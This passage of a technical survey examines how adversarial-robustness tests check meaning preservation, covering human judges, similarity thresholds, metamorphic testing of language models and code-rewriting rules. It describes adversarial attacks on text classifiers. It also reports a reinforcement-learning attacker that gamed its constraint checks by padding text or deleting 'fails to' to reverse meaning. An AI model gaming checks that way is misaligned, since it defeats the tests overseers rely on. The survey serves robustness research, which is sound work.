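| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

TextFooler's altered texts kept their label almost as often as unaltered texts did, but their ratings for preserving meaning were about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". A judge guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so the results for BAE and CLARE are barely better than chance.

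Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Such suspicion matters for a phishing e-mail or a fake news story, which has to look genuine to work. But it doesn't show that the meaning changed, since a clumsy sentence can still have the same meaning as the original.

Dyrmishi and colleagues chose their sample to cover different amounts of change, up to 40% of a text's words, so the averages don't describe what each attack typically produces. FGA and IGA never change more than 20%, which may partly explain why they scored highest on meaning. The participants also gave only about 1,900 labels for the 3,168 altered texts, so most texts got one label or none. That is enough data to compare attacks but too little to certify any single text.

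### From several answers to one verdict

Certifying an individual text requires several judges and a rule for combining their answers. An average can hide disagreement. If seven judges rate a pair 5 and three rate it 2, the average is 4.1, so the pair passes even though three judges thought its meaning had changed. In the study by Morris and colleagues, on average only about five of the ten judges chose the most common of the five ratings, though the others may have chosen a neighbouring one.

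A vote lets the tester decide how much disagreement to allow. Suppose five judges choose between two labels, each is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows how often each voting rule would accept a text.

| Votes required for the original label | Label unchanged (should pass) | Label changed (should fail) |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| At least four | 83.5% | 0.2% |
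| All five | 44.4% | under 0.01% |

Requiring four votes instead of three to accept a text cuts false accepts by a factor of twelve, but the panel then rejects about one in six valid texts.

In practice, judges' mistakes are not independent. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested its crowd workers on 100 unaltered items from each of five language tasks. On MNLI, an inference task, individual workers were right 80.4% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time with three workers and 95% with five. The actual vote was right 85% of the time, so the workers tended to get the same items wrong, and extra judges don't help much with such items.

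Researchers often report how consistent their judges were as a kappa score, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two judges agree on 92% of pairs. If each says "same meaning" half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If each says "same meaning" 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16. Judges who say "same meaning" for nearly every pair can therefore have high raw agreement but a low kappa, even when almost all the pairs do preserve meaning.

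Agreement also depends on how definite the question is. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), two annotators agreed well on whether a model had correctly applied a requested type of paraphrase (kappa 0.80). Agreement was only moderate when annotators ranked paraphrases by preference (0.52 on a different measure).

### How many candidates did the AdvGLUE judges reject?

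Wang, Xu and colleagues built AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarial examples for five tasks from the GLUE collection of language tests. They generated candidates with automatic attacks on three models and put them through two automatic filters. One kept only candidates that fooled all three models, and the other removed word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining candidate, which entered the benchmark only if at least four chose the original label. If fewer than four agreed on any label, the candidate was treated much like an input that the oracle can't label.

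Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the candidates either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators. Their breakdown doesn't support this, because automatic filters removed most of the candidates before anyone saw them. The table gives averages over five word-level attacks, and its last column is calculated from their figures.

| Task | Removed by automatic filters | Removed by judges | Kept | Share of judged candidates rejected |
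|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI (inference) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE (inference) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

The judges rejected between 53% and 71% of the candidates they saw. The other candidates were removed because they did not fool all three models, which is little evidence that the edits changed the meaning. A candidate that fools only one model may still be a valid adversarial example for that model. This filter may even have raised the judges' rejection rate, because an edit that really turns a positive review into a negative one should change every good model's answer and so pass easily.

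Rejection rates depended heavily on the type of edit. On SST-2, judges rejected 63% of the candidates they saw from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which introduces typos. Readers can usually recover the intended word from a typo, but not from a bad synonym.

On unaltered items, the workers' kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across the five tasks. On the perturbed candidates it averaged between 0.11 and 0.38, although the workers had passed the same training, so the edits had made the texts harder to label. Kappa rose to between 0.44 and 0.67 in the final benchmark, after the four-vote rule had removed the texts on which the workers disagreed most, so the rise is not evidence that the judging improved.

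### Using judges to set an automatic threshold

People can't judge every candidate in a search. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per judgement and collected ten for each pair, so a pair cost 60 cents. At that price, judging all 1.14 million three-word changes to the earlier twenty-word review would cost $684,000. They instead used a small number of human judgements to set the thresholds of an automatic check:

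1. They showed judges pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From the answers, they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the vectors of the two words.
2. With that limit in place, they generated altered texts at five levels of similarity between whole sentences, from 0.95 to 0.99.
3. Judges rated 100 texts from each level. At 0.98 they agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived, so this became the second threshold.
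4. The search then ran with both thresholds and a grammar checker.

TextFooler's search method stayed the same, so any change in its success rate came from the stricter rules. Only the three review datasets had human ratings.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved, before and after (1–5) | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
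| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The success rate fell from at least 85% to under 15% on every dataset. The limit on word vectors had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other rules, the rate rose to between 53% and 87%.

Much of the original success clearly depended on loose rules, but a strict threshold also rejects some changes that preserve meaning, and the study didn't measure how many. The word-pair question adds to this problem because it gives judges no context, and some words are interchangeable only in certain sentences. The thresholds also let some bad changes through, because the pass mark applied to the average of a sample and individual texts could fall below it. The Yelp average itself was slightly under 4.

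### Inattention, missing expertise and unclear originals

Crowd workers are paid by the item, so some answer quickly or without understanding the task. To qualify for the AdvGLUE work, a person had to label at least 85% of twenty ordinary items correctly. Of the about 100 people who tried each task, 70 qualified for film-review sentiment but only 33 for MNLI, even though the training included written instructions and worked examples. A study without a qualifying test may collect many answers from people who can't do the task.

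Testers can also mix in items with known answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues required their paid participants to pass two attention checks. Morris and colleagues restricted their study to workers with a long record of approved tasks, and afterwards recommended adding some easy items of this kind and rejecting the work of anyone who did badly on them.

Even careful judges need to know enough for the task. Almost any adult can say whether a film review is positive, and in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants' level of English made no difference to how well they labelled the texts. Participants had more trouble with grammar. As the number of altered words grew, they reported fewer grammatical errors, while an automatic grammar checker found more. Questions about mathematics, medicine or law need judges who know the subject, because a layperson may not notice that a missing "of" has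 changed a calculation. These judges cost more, so studies that use them tend to be small, which makes their estimates less precise. If judges approve 92 out of 100 sampled pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%.

Some texts have no clear label even before anyone changes them. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues disagreed with the recorded label for 11% of unaltered texts. Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. This was reasonable, since those texts had no majority sentiment to compare with the original, but it means the 93% for TextFooler covers only texts that the judges rated positive or negative on average. A tester can avoid some of this trouble by having judges label the originals too and dropping those without a clear label before the attack.

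### Paraphrases written by language models

Recent studies often give judges stricter criteria, because a paraphrase can be fluent and still change a detail. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 question pairs by majority vote. They were instructed to reject any paraphrase that added, dropped or altered an important entity, relation or condition, or changed what the question asked for. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues asked annotators whether two questions "ask the exact same thing".

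*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. In the terms used here, that is closer to label-preserving than to meaning-preserving. Three experts applied this standard to questions with typos, deleted words, and merged or split words, and all three made the same judgement on 89% of them. The study's main figure, that 99.8% of such changes were harmless, comes from a judge model, not from these experts.

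The same study had experts rate GPT-4o's paraphrases on a five-point quality scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Careful judges and generous ones are hard to tell apart when nearly every rating is high, so Romanou and colleagues included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to check that the experts would use the bottom of the scale. The experts' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large gaps between ratings more than small ones, was 0.78. If that figure includes the poor paraphrases, they probably raised it, since judges easily agree on obviously bad items.

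These ratings are much better than the 3.28 that TextFooler's word swaps received, but the comparison favors the newer method because GPT-4o's paraphrases were not written to fool a model, whereas every TextFooler example in the earlier study had already changed the target model's answer. Suppose that 2% of a set of paraphrases change the correct answer, and that the target model changes its answer to match every time. Suppose it also wrongly changes its answer on 5% of the sound paraphrases. It then changes its answer on 6.9% of the whole set, and 29% of those changes are correct. Judges who checked a random sample would find about 98% of the paraphrases sound, so they also need to check a sample of the cases where the model's answer changed.

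Small error rates also add up when a test uses several paraphrases of each question. Annotators in the study by Faghih and colleagues judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. If 5% of accepted paraphrases independently asked something different, 23% of sets of five would contain at least one changed question. The study found that a model gave conflicting answers within up to 47% of paraphrase sets. Some of those conflicts may come from the paraphrases rather than the model, although a changed question won't always produce a conflict. The study's comparison between the original answer and the majority answer is safer, because one bad paraphrase rarely changes the majority.

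*SPARTA* (2025) did examine paraphrases from attacks. It tests models that mark the part of an image described in a written prompt. Its authors labelled 310 pairs of original and adversarial prompts themselves and settled unclear cases by discussion. They took 210 of the pairs from those given the top score by an automatic paraphrase detector, because the detector made most of its errors there, often accepting prompts that were not true paraphrases. Some prompts were so long or abstract that they read like riddles. Discussion can resolve a misreading, but the final labels are then no longer independent opinions. These judges had also built one of the attacks they were assessing.

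## What goes wrong when a model's score is the only check?

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many robustness tests rely on automated results instead. Some testers count every change in the target model's answer as a failure, assuming without an oracle that the perturbation preserved the meaning. Others replace the oracle with a second model, which makes mistakes of its own. They accept any perturbation if this model's similarity score for the original and perturbed texts is above a threshold.

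### Which changed answers are correct?

When a perturbation changes the correct label, a good model should change its answer too. A test that checks only whether the answer changed counts these correct responses as failures.

Suppose a tester tries 10,000 perturbations on a model that chooses between two labels. Of these, 10% change the correct label, and the model switches to the new label in 95% of those cases. The rest leave the correct label unchanged, but 2% of them make the model switch to the wrong one.

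| Perturbations | Number | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label changed | 1,000 | 950 |
| Correct label unchanged | 9,000 | 180 |

The test reports 1,130 failures, but 950 of them, or 84%, are correct answers. In general, if q is the share of perturbations that change the label, r the share of those that the model notices, and s the share of harmless perturbations that fool it, then

share of changed answers that are correct = qr / (qr + (1 − q)s).

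Now suppose that a better model wrongly changes its answer on only 0.2% of the harmless perturbations. It makes 18 such mistakes, but the test reports 968 failures, 98% of which are correct answers. A changed answer is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake when the model is better. The better model makes 90% fewer of these mistakes, but the reported failure rate falls only from 11.3% to 9.7%.

A search magnifies the problem because it needs only one changed answer per input. If it tries 50 of these perturbations on each input, and their effects are independent, the better model will change its answer at least once on 99% of inputs, but harmless perturbations will cause a change on only about 9% of inputs.

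Using perturbations that change the label less often helps, but testing a good model requires such changes to be very rare. If 1% of perturbations change the label, the share of changed answers that are correct drops to 32% for the first model but only to 83% for the better model.

Image benchmarks have a similar problem when their builders keep only the images that some model gets wrong, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the image is mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, which was filtered this way. For the five most accurate of 103 models, 42% to 48% of errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. Correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.2% to 55.5%.

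### How many reported failures are real?

In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms in tests of text classifiers. They took 400 texts from each of five datasets and altered them with four methods, which gave 8,000 test cases. The BERT-based classifiers failed 3,262 of these according to the original labels. Three crowd workers then labelled each of 500 reported failures, 100 from each dataset.

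The workers' majority label differed from the original label for 44% of the sample. In one test case, a particle-swarm attack had replaced "frustrating" with "sparkling" in "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" and kept the original label. The workers also rated whether the meaning was preserved, and 71% of the sample failed that check.

The estimated number of cases that exposed real errors is about 1,827 out of 8,000. Huang and colleagues give this number as 1,435, but 1,435 is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimated number of false alarms.

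Even the 44% may overstate how often the classifiers were right. People mislabel some unaltered texts, as they did 11% of the time in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Two of the five datasets also have three possible labels, so when the correct label changes, a classifier can change its answer and still be wrong.

A larger study used metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two answers instead of checking either answer against a label. For example, the relation might be that a question and its paraphrase get the same answer. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran 561,267 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations. On average, the models' answers broke the relation in 18% of the tests. The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults.

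Faulty input transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. One was supposed to introduce a harmless misspelling but turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Other false alarms came from comparing answers with a similarity score, which was sometimes too low for two replies that both meant "unknown". Two correct answers could also differ in meaning. For example, a model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related could answer "son" one time and "successor" the next.

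For the square function, the input change is exact and the outputs are numbers, so a violation always means a bug. But a relation such as "paraphrase the input" is only a guideline, and each implementation of it can introduce different errors. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the study, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Rerunning a test doesn't reveal a faulty input. Cho and colleagues reran each failed test until it had been run ten times. Of the failures caused by bad input transformations, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. This makes sense because a question whose meaning has changed will keep getting a different answer, while a real fault may depend on chance in the model's output.

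The 62% is an average over combinations of model, task and relation, with about three violations sampled from each. A relation that rarely failed therefore counts as much as one that failed constantly, so the share of real faults among all violations could be quite different. Because of the selection effect, better models should also have a smaller share of real faults, but the share was similar for all three models. Their failure rates, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2, may be too close together to show the effect.

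Even with a fixed answer key, a model can be marked wrong because an edit changed the question's meaning. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text, edits the question in a multiple-choice test but not the options or the key. It treats any switch to a wrong option as a fault. But an edit to the question can make a different option correct, so the tool also needs a second language model to rate whether the original and edited questions are equivalent.

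### What does a similarity threshold let through?

Most similarity checks compute the cosine similarity between vectors representing the two words or texts. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, investigated which bad substitutions such checks accept. They began with 26,600 word replacements made in news stories by PWWS, an attack that takes substitutes from WordNet and has no similarity check. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used, and 75% were synonyms of the word in some other sense. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it".

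They then tested whether word vectors could separate synonyms for the right sense of a word from various bad substitutes. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Bad substitute | Separation from right-sense synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym of another sense | 0.627 |
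| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

The check catches antonyms because these vectors were adjusted to separate them. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.846 between "accept" and "reject" in BERT's unadjusted vectors.

Other forms of a word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", often scored higher than real synonyms. Raising the threshold can therefore remove good substitutes and keep ungrammatical ones. Chiang and Lee saw this in the version of TextFooler whose stricter limits had sharply cut its success rate. Its remaining edits often put verbs in the wrong form, and its grammar checker missed many of these errors. When the researchers deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

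Scores for whole passages were even less useful. The researchers replaced up to ten words in each news story and measured the similarity of the text around each change. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, above CLARE's threshold of 0.7. TextFooler has a higher threshold, 0.878, but one of its successful attacks changed "arthritis" to "bursitis" and "Singapore" to "Malaysia". Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, so no threshold could have separated them.

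These results rely on WordNet and on software that predicts the sense of each word, with no human judges. They also measure changes in meaning, not in the correct label. A story about bursitis in Malaysia probably belongs in the same news category as one about arthritis in Singapore, so the 75% figure for wrong-sense synonyms doesn't imply that 75% of the reported failures were false alarms.

Newer similarity models still have trouble with negation. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), a test of text embeddings, the models got sentences with reversed polarity wrong 29% of the time. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that extra funding may be available for a grant programme. Inserting "not" before "be available" produces a sentence whose similarity to the original is still 0.98.

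Much of this comes from word overlap. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared small edits that reversed a statement with faithful restatements in new words. The reversal moved the vector less in all 180 comparisons, but it also shared far more words with the original. When the researchers matched the amount of overlap, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The vectors therefore do reflect reversals, but a single threshold mostly measures how many words have changed. It will tend to accept one-word edits whatever they do to the meaning, and reject some good paraphrases.

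Huang and colleagues designed AEON to reduce this problem. It compares both the whole text and the few words around each edit, so that the unchanged words don't hide the change. It also estimates how natural the new text sounds. Filtering with AEON reduced false alarms from 44% to 26%. The threshold has to vary by task, because changing "I watched the movie at home" to "at cinema" doesn't affect whether a review is positive but may change what can be inferred from the sentence.

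### How does a search find the check's mistakes?

A check can look excellent on a random sample and still fail during an attack. For the better model in the invented example, with 10% of perturbations changing the label, a check that rejects 95% of those and 20% of the harmless ones would pass a set that is 99.3% harmless. But the model changes its answer on 95% of the label-changing perturbations and only 0.2% of the harmless ones, so 77% of the reported failures would be correct answers.

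A search also gives the check many chances to fail. The twenty-word film review discussed earlier had 19,000 possible two-word changes. If half of them altered the meaning and the check wrongly accepted one in a thousand of those, about ten would pass. Reversing the meaning is one of the most reliable ways to change a good model's answer, so a search that tries all the candidates is likely to find one of the ten.

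When a perturbation changes a sentence's meaning but still gets a high similarity score, the fault lies in the similarity model. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an inference example whose premise is that two bearded men are sitting side by side. The perturbation changed the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The target model correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, but the two hypotheses had a similarity of 0.93, so a typical test would have counted the correct answer as the target model's error.

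Morris then attacked the similarity models directly by replacing at least three words with antonyms while keeping the score above the threshold. These attacks succeeded less than half as often as ordinary attacks on classifiers with the same threshold, and Morris concluded that most reported examples may be genuine. This is weak evidence because an ordinary attack can use any synonym in WordNet, while the attack on the similarity model needs three words with antonyms that fit the context, which many short sentences lack. In addition, nobody checked whether the ordinary attacks preserved meaning.

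Training a model to pass a check gives a more direct view of the problem. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used reinforcement learning to turn a paraphrasing model into an attacker. The reward was larger the more a paraphrase lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label, but it was zero if the paraphrase failed any check. The checks required:

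- a similarity score of at least 0.8;
- a probability below 20% that the paraphrase contradicted the original, according to an inference model;
- a probability of at least 50% that the sentence was acceptable English.

The original review said the film *Safe Conduct* "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". During training, the model cut the review down to the title, padded it with "and and and", added phone numbers, or dropped "fails to", which reversed the meaning. Some of these changes got past the checks. Roth and colleagues then added two more rules, one against large changes in length and one against adding words such as "nonetheless".

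With these rules in place, training raised the success rate on financial news from 11% to 88%. But in a small human check, only 59% of the trained model's examples kept the correct label, compared with all of the untrained model's. If these proportions held for every reported success, training would still have raised the real success rate from 11%, but to about 52% instead of 88%.

An attack can count as successful even when the model's new answer is correct. In one attack that researchers ran for comparison, the target model classified questions by the kind of answer they call for. The attack changed "How can I get some free technical information" to "When can I get some free technical information", and the model's answer changed from "description" to "number", the category that includes dates.

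### What if the answer should have changed?

A test that counts only changed answers also rewards a model for missing real changes. Model A below is the first model from the invented example. Model B wrongly changes its answer on the same share of harmless perturbations, but it correctly changes its answer far less often when the label changes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes noticed | 95% | 30% |
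| Harmless perturbations that fool it | 2% | 2% |
| Reported failure rate | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| Actual share of wrong answers | 2.3% | 8.8% |

Model B looks more than twice as robust, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers.

Tramèr and colleagues found real models with this fault. They used an automatic method to alter pictures of handwritten digits so that each resembled the closest training image of a different digit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images. Alterations that one of the researchers made by hand succeeded on 88%.

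The researchers tested an image classifier that was proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatically altered images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, and for many of these images the label should have changed.

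Training for robustness made this fault worse. When a change within a limit of 0.3 altered the label people gave an image, an ordinary model gave the new label 33% of the time, while a model trained to resist changes within the same limit never did. These percentages come from a small number of images, but models trained with larger limits also agreed less with people. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, though models trained with large limits still did worse than the ordinary one. All of these tests used handwritten digits, the only images for which strongly robust models existed at the time.

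*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes how some classifiers turn every pixel fully black or white before classifying an image. This step removes most small changes, which makes the model robust, but it can also make a picture that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

Language models that write code can also ignore changes that matter. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) swapped single words or units in programming tasks, which could change what the program had to do, but fewer than half of the six models adapted. With 90% of the prompt deleted, about 85% of the generated programs still passed the original tests, which suggests that the models had memorised the tasks. The models would have appeared robust in a test that counted only changed results.

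An unchanged answer may also have been wrong from the start. In about 27% of the metamorphic tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation still held, so the test passed.

### What is an unchecked score still good for?

Changed answers still show people where to look for real failures. In the invented example with the better model, a person checking perturbations at random would find a harmless one that fooled the model about once in 550 tries. Checking only those that changed the model's answer would find one about once in 54 tries, but would not reveal the 50 label changes that the model missed. Cho and colleagues suggest also ranking the violations by relation type and similarity score, so that people first check those most likely to be real.

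In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) proposes running the same tests whenever a model or prompt changes and watching for a shift in the failure rate. One relation can generate millions of tests without labels, and false alarms matter less when the tester only compares one version with the next. This method works well for detecting a change but is less reliable for telling whether the change is an improvement. If an updated model detects 95% of label changes instead of 50%, its reported failure rate in the invented example rises from 6.8% to 11.3%, even though the model has improved. A tester who sees a shift should look at the individual cases where the two versions disagree.

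Researchers disagree about using unchecked failures as training data. Cho and colleagues think that some false alarms matter less in training than in testing, whereas Huang and colleagues warn that training on false alarms can make a model worse. The warning seems right when the false alarm has the wrong label. Training a classifier to label "a sparkling patchwork" as negative teaches it to ignore the word that determines the correct label. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on cases that AEON had rated highly became more accurate and more robust.

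## How can one tell whether rewritten source code still means the same?

Source code is easier to check than English because a tester can run it. Most perturbations of code also come from fixed rules, such as "rename a variable", which should preserve behaviour in any program. If a rule is correct, nobody has to check its outputs one by one.

### When is each common rewrite safe?

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications that used rules of this kind, called semantic-preserving transformations. Renaming variables was the most common and appeared in 25 of them. Twelve added dead code, which never runs or has no effect, and nine turned `for` loops into `while` loops. Each rewrite is safe only under certain conditions:

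| Rewrite | Safe if | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | Every use changes, and the new name isn't already in use | A Python caller that passes the old name, as in `area(width=3)`, stops working |
| Insert dead code | The new code can't affect anything else | It reuses the name of a variable that the program needs |
| Turn `for` into `while` | The counter advances on every path through the loop | A `continue` statement skips the update, so the loop never ends |
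| Reorder two statements | Neither changes anything that the other uses | `y = x` moves ahead of `x = 5` |
| Swap the branches of an `if` | The rewrite also negates the condition | The program takes the wrong branch |
| Rephrase a condition | Both forms agree for every possible value | The forms differ for a special value |
| Move part of an expression into a new variable | Computing that part earlier is harmless | In `b != 0 and a / b > 1`, the division now runs even when `b` is 0 |

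*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* gives a safe and a broken version of every rewrite in the table except dead code. Even the safe versions can change the code's meaning in unusual cases. For example, one replaces `a < b` with `not (a >= b)`, which is equivalent for whole numbers but not for NaN, the floating-point value that stands for an undefined result. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so the original condition is false and the new one is true.

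Code that never runs can also break a program. This Python function should return 20% of a price:

```python
rate = 0.2

def tax(price):
    if False:
        rate = 0
    return price * rate
```

The function works without the `if` block. The block contains an assignment to `rate`, so Python treats that name as a local variable throughout the function. The local variable never gets a value, and the call fails.

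Testers can reduce these risks by restricting where a rule applies. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) limits its renaming attack, ALERT, to local variables that the code snippet defines and initialises. The new name must not already occur in the snippet, and the attack skips any variable that has the same name as a data field.

### Do published transformations preserve behaviour?

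Hort and colleagues wanted to know whether combining a vulnerability detector's predictions on several rewritten versions of the same function makes the detector more accurate. The 28 publications described 94 different transformations. Nineteen of the publications had released their code, seven of those supported C or C++, and four of the seven offered more than one transformation. These four supplied 39 transformations.

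The researchers applied each of 39 transformations to functions from Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects. They read up to 20 outputs of each transformation by hand and could stop early if they found an error. They found that 23 of the transformations changed what the code did.

One faulty transformation moved the declaration of a variable into a loop. A reconstruction of the case starts with this C code:

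```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) total += b[i];
```

The transformation turns it into this:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) total += b[i];
```

The new `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop refers to an undeclared variable and the code doesn't compile. The rule needed to check that nothing outside the first loop used `i`. The mistake can go unnoticed if the file has a global variable called `i`, because the new version then compiles, but the second loop overwrites the global variable.

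Of the 39 transformations, 23 (59%) made at least one mistake, but this doesn't measure how many outputs were wrong. Some mistakes arose because the researchers used the transformations outside their original setting. Several were designed for whole files, but Devign contains single functions. One renaming rule failed on functions containing assembly code, which its developers had not considered. The result is strong evidence that testers can't reuse a published transformation on new code without checking it, but weaker evidence that the original studies were wrong.

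The 16 transformations that passed may still fail on some functions. If a transformation fails on a share p of functions, the chance that 20 random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)²⁰. A transformation that fails on one function in twenty therefore has a 36% chance of passing. At 95% confidence, 20 correct outputs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, someone would have to read 299 outputs without finding an error.

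The 16 remaining transformations changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors 49% of the time, even though the four that applied to every function altered only whitespace, comments or dead code. Averaging the predictions over the rewritten versions lowered the better detector's accuracy to 52.5%, from 64.7% on the original functions alone.

### What does each check miss?

A tester who doesn't trust a rule can check its outputs in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

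| Check | What a pass shows | A change that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | `a < b` becomes `a > b` |
| Compiling | The names and types fit together | A loop uses the wrong variable of the right type |
| Running existing tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | An edit to a branch that no test reaches |
| Comparing outputs on random inputs | Both versions agree on many inputs | A new special case for `x == 123456789` |
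| Bounded verification | Both versions agree on every input up to a size limit | A difference that appears only in longer lists |
| Proof | Both versions agree on every input that the theorem covers | A change in something the theorem leaves out, such as running time |

Existing tests often have gaps. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) built 67,658 pairs of small Python programs and used tests to check whether the edit in each pair changed the program's behaviour. They had to write an extra test for eight of the original programs because the existing tests missed an edge case. They also dropped any edit that should have changed the behaviour but passed every test. Dropping these edits makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the subtlest changes from the benchmark.

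A tester can run both versions on random inputs and compare their outputs, without working out the correct answers by hand. But random inputs rarely trigger special cases. If the two versions differ only on the input 123456789, a million random 32-bit numbers have about a 0.02% chance of including it.

A bounded verifier limits the size of the inputs and how many times each loop can run, then translates both programs into a logical formula. The formula has a solution only if some allowed input makes the outputs differ. An automatic solver searches for a solution, and any it finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the programs agree on every input within the limits. The computation required can grow quickly, because a program with 20 independent two-way branches has more than a million possible paths.

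Suppose a function counts the negative numbers in a list, and a rewrite stores the count in a single byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255. The new version parses, compiles, and passes tests on short lists, random tests on lists of up to 100 items, and bounded verification on lists of up to 20. But on a list with 256 negative numbers, the counter wraps around and the function returns 0 instead of 256. An attempt to prove the two versions equivalent would fail because of this case, unless the proof's definition of the language puts no limit on the size of numbers.

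Two programs are not equivalent if they give different outputs for the same input, provided the input is allowed and each program's output for it never varies. Matching outputs on a sample of inputs can't prove that they are equivalent, so Li and colleagues labelled a pair of assembly programs in EquiBench equivalent only after formal verification, and inequivalent only after a failed test. Their labels for programming-contest solutions are less certain, because contest websites accept any solution that passes a limited set of tests.

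When a proof isn't practical, testers can combine weaker checks. For *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) started with 2,195 pairs of Java methods that three human reviewers had judged. They ran every pair on tests from two independent generators and kept only the pairs whose labels both sets of tests confirmed.

### Rewrites and proofs written by language models

A proof can show that one rewritten program means the same as the original, or that a transformation preserves the meaning of every program it rewrites. The second kind of proof takes more work, but it gives a guarantee that checking a sample of outputs cannot. Developers of verified compilers write such proofs because a compiler is a chain of transformations.

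Language models can now do much of this work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how a coding agent with human guidance wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one transformation in days. Human experts had needed months for a closely related one, though the agent had the easier task because it adapted known techniques. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to the proof assistant Lean in six weeks.

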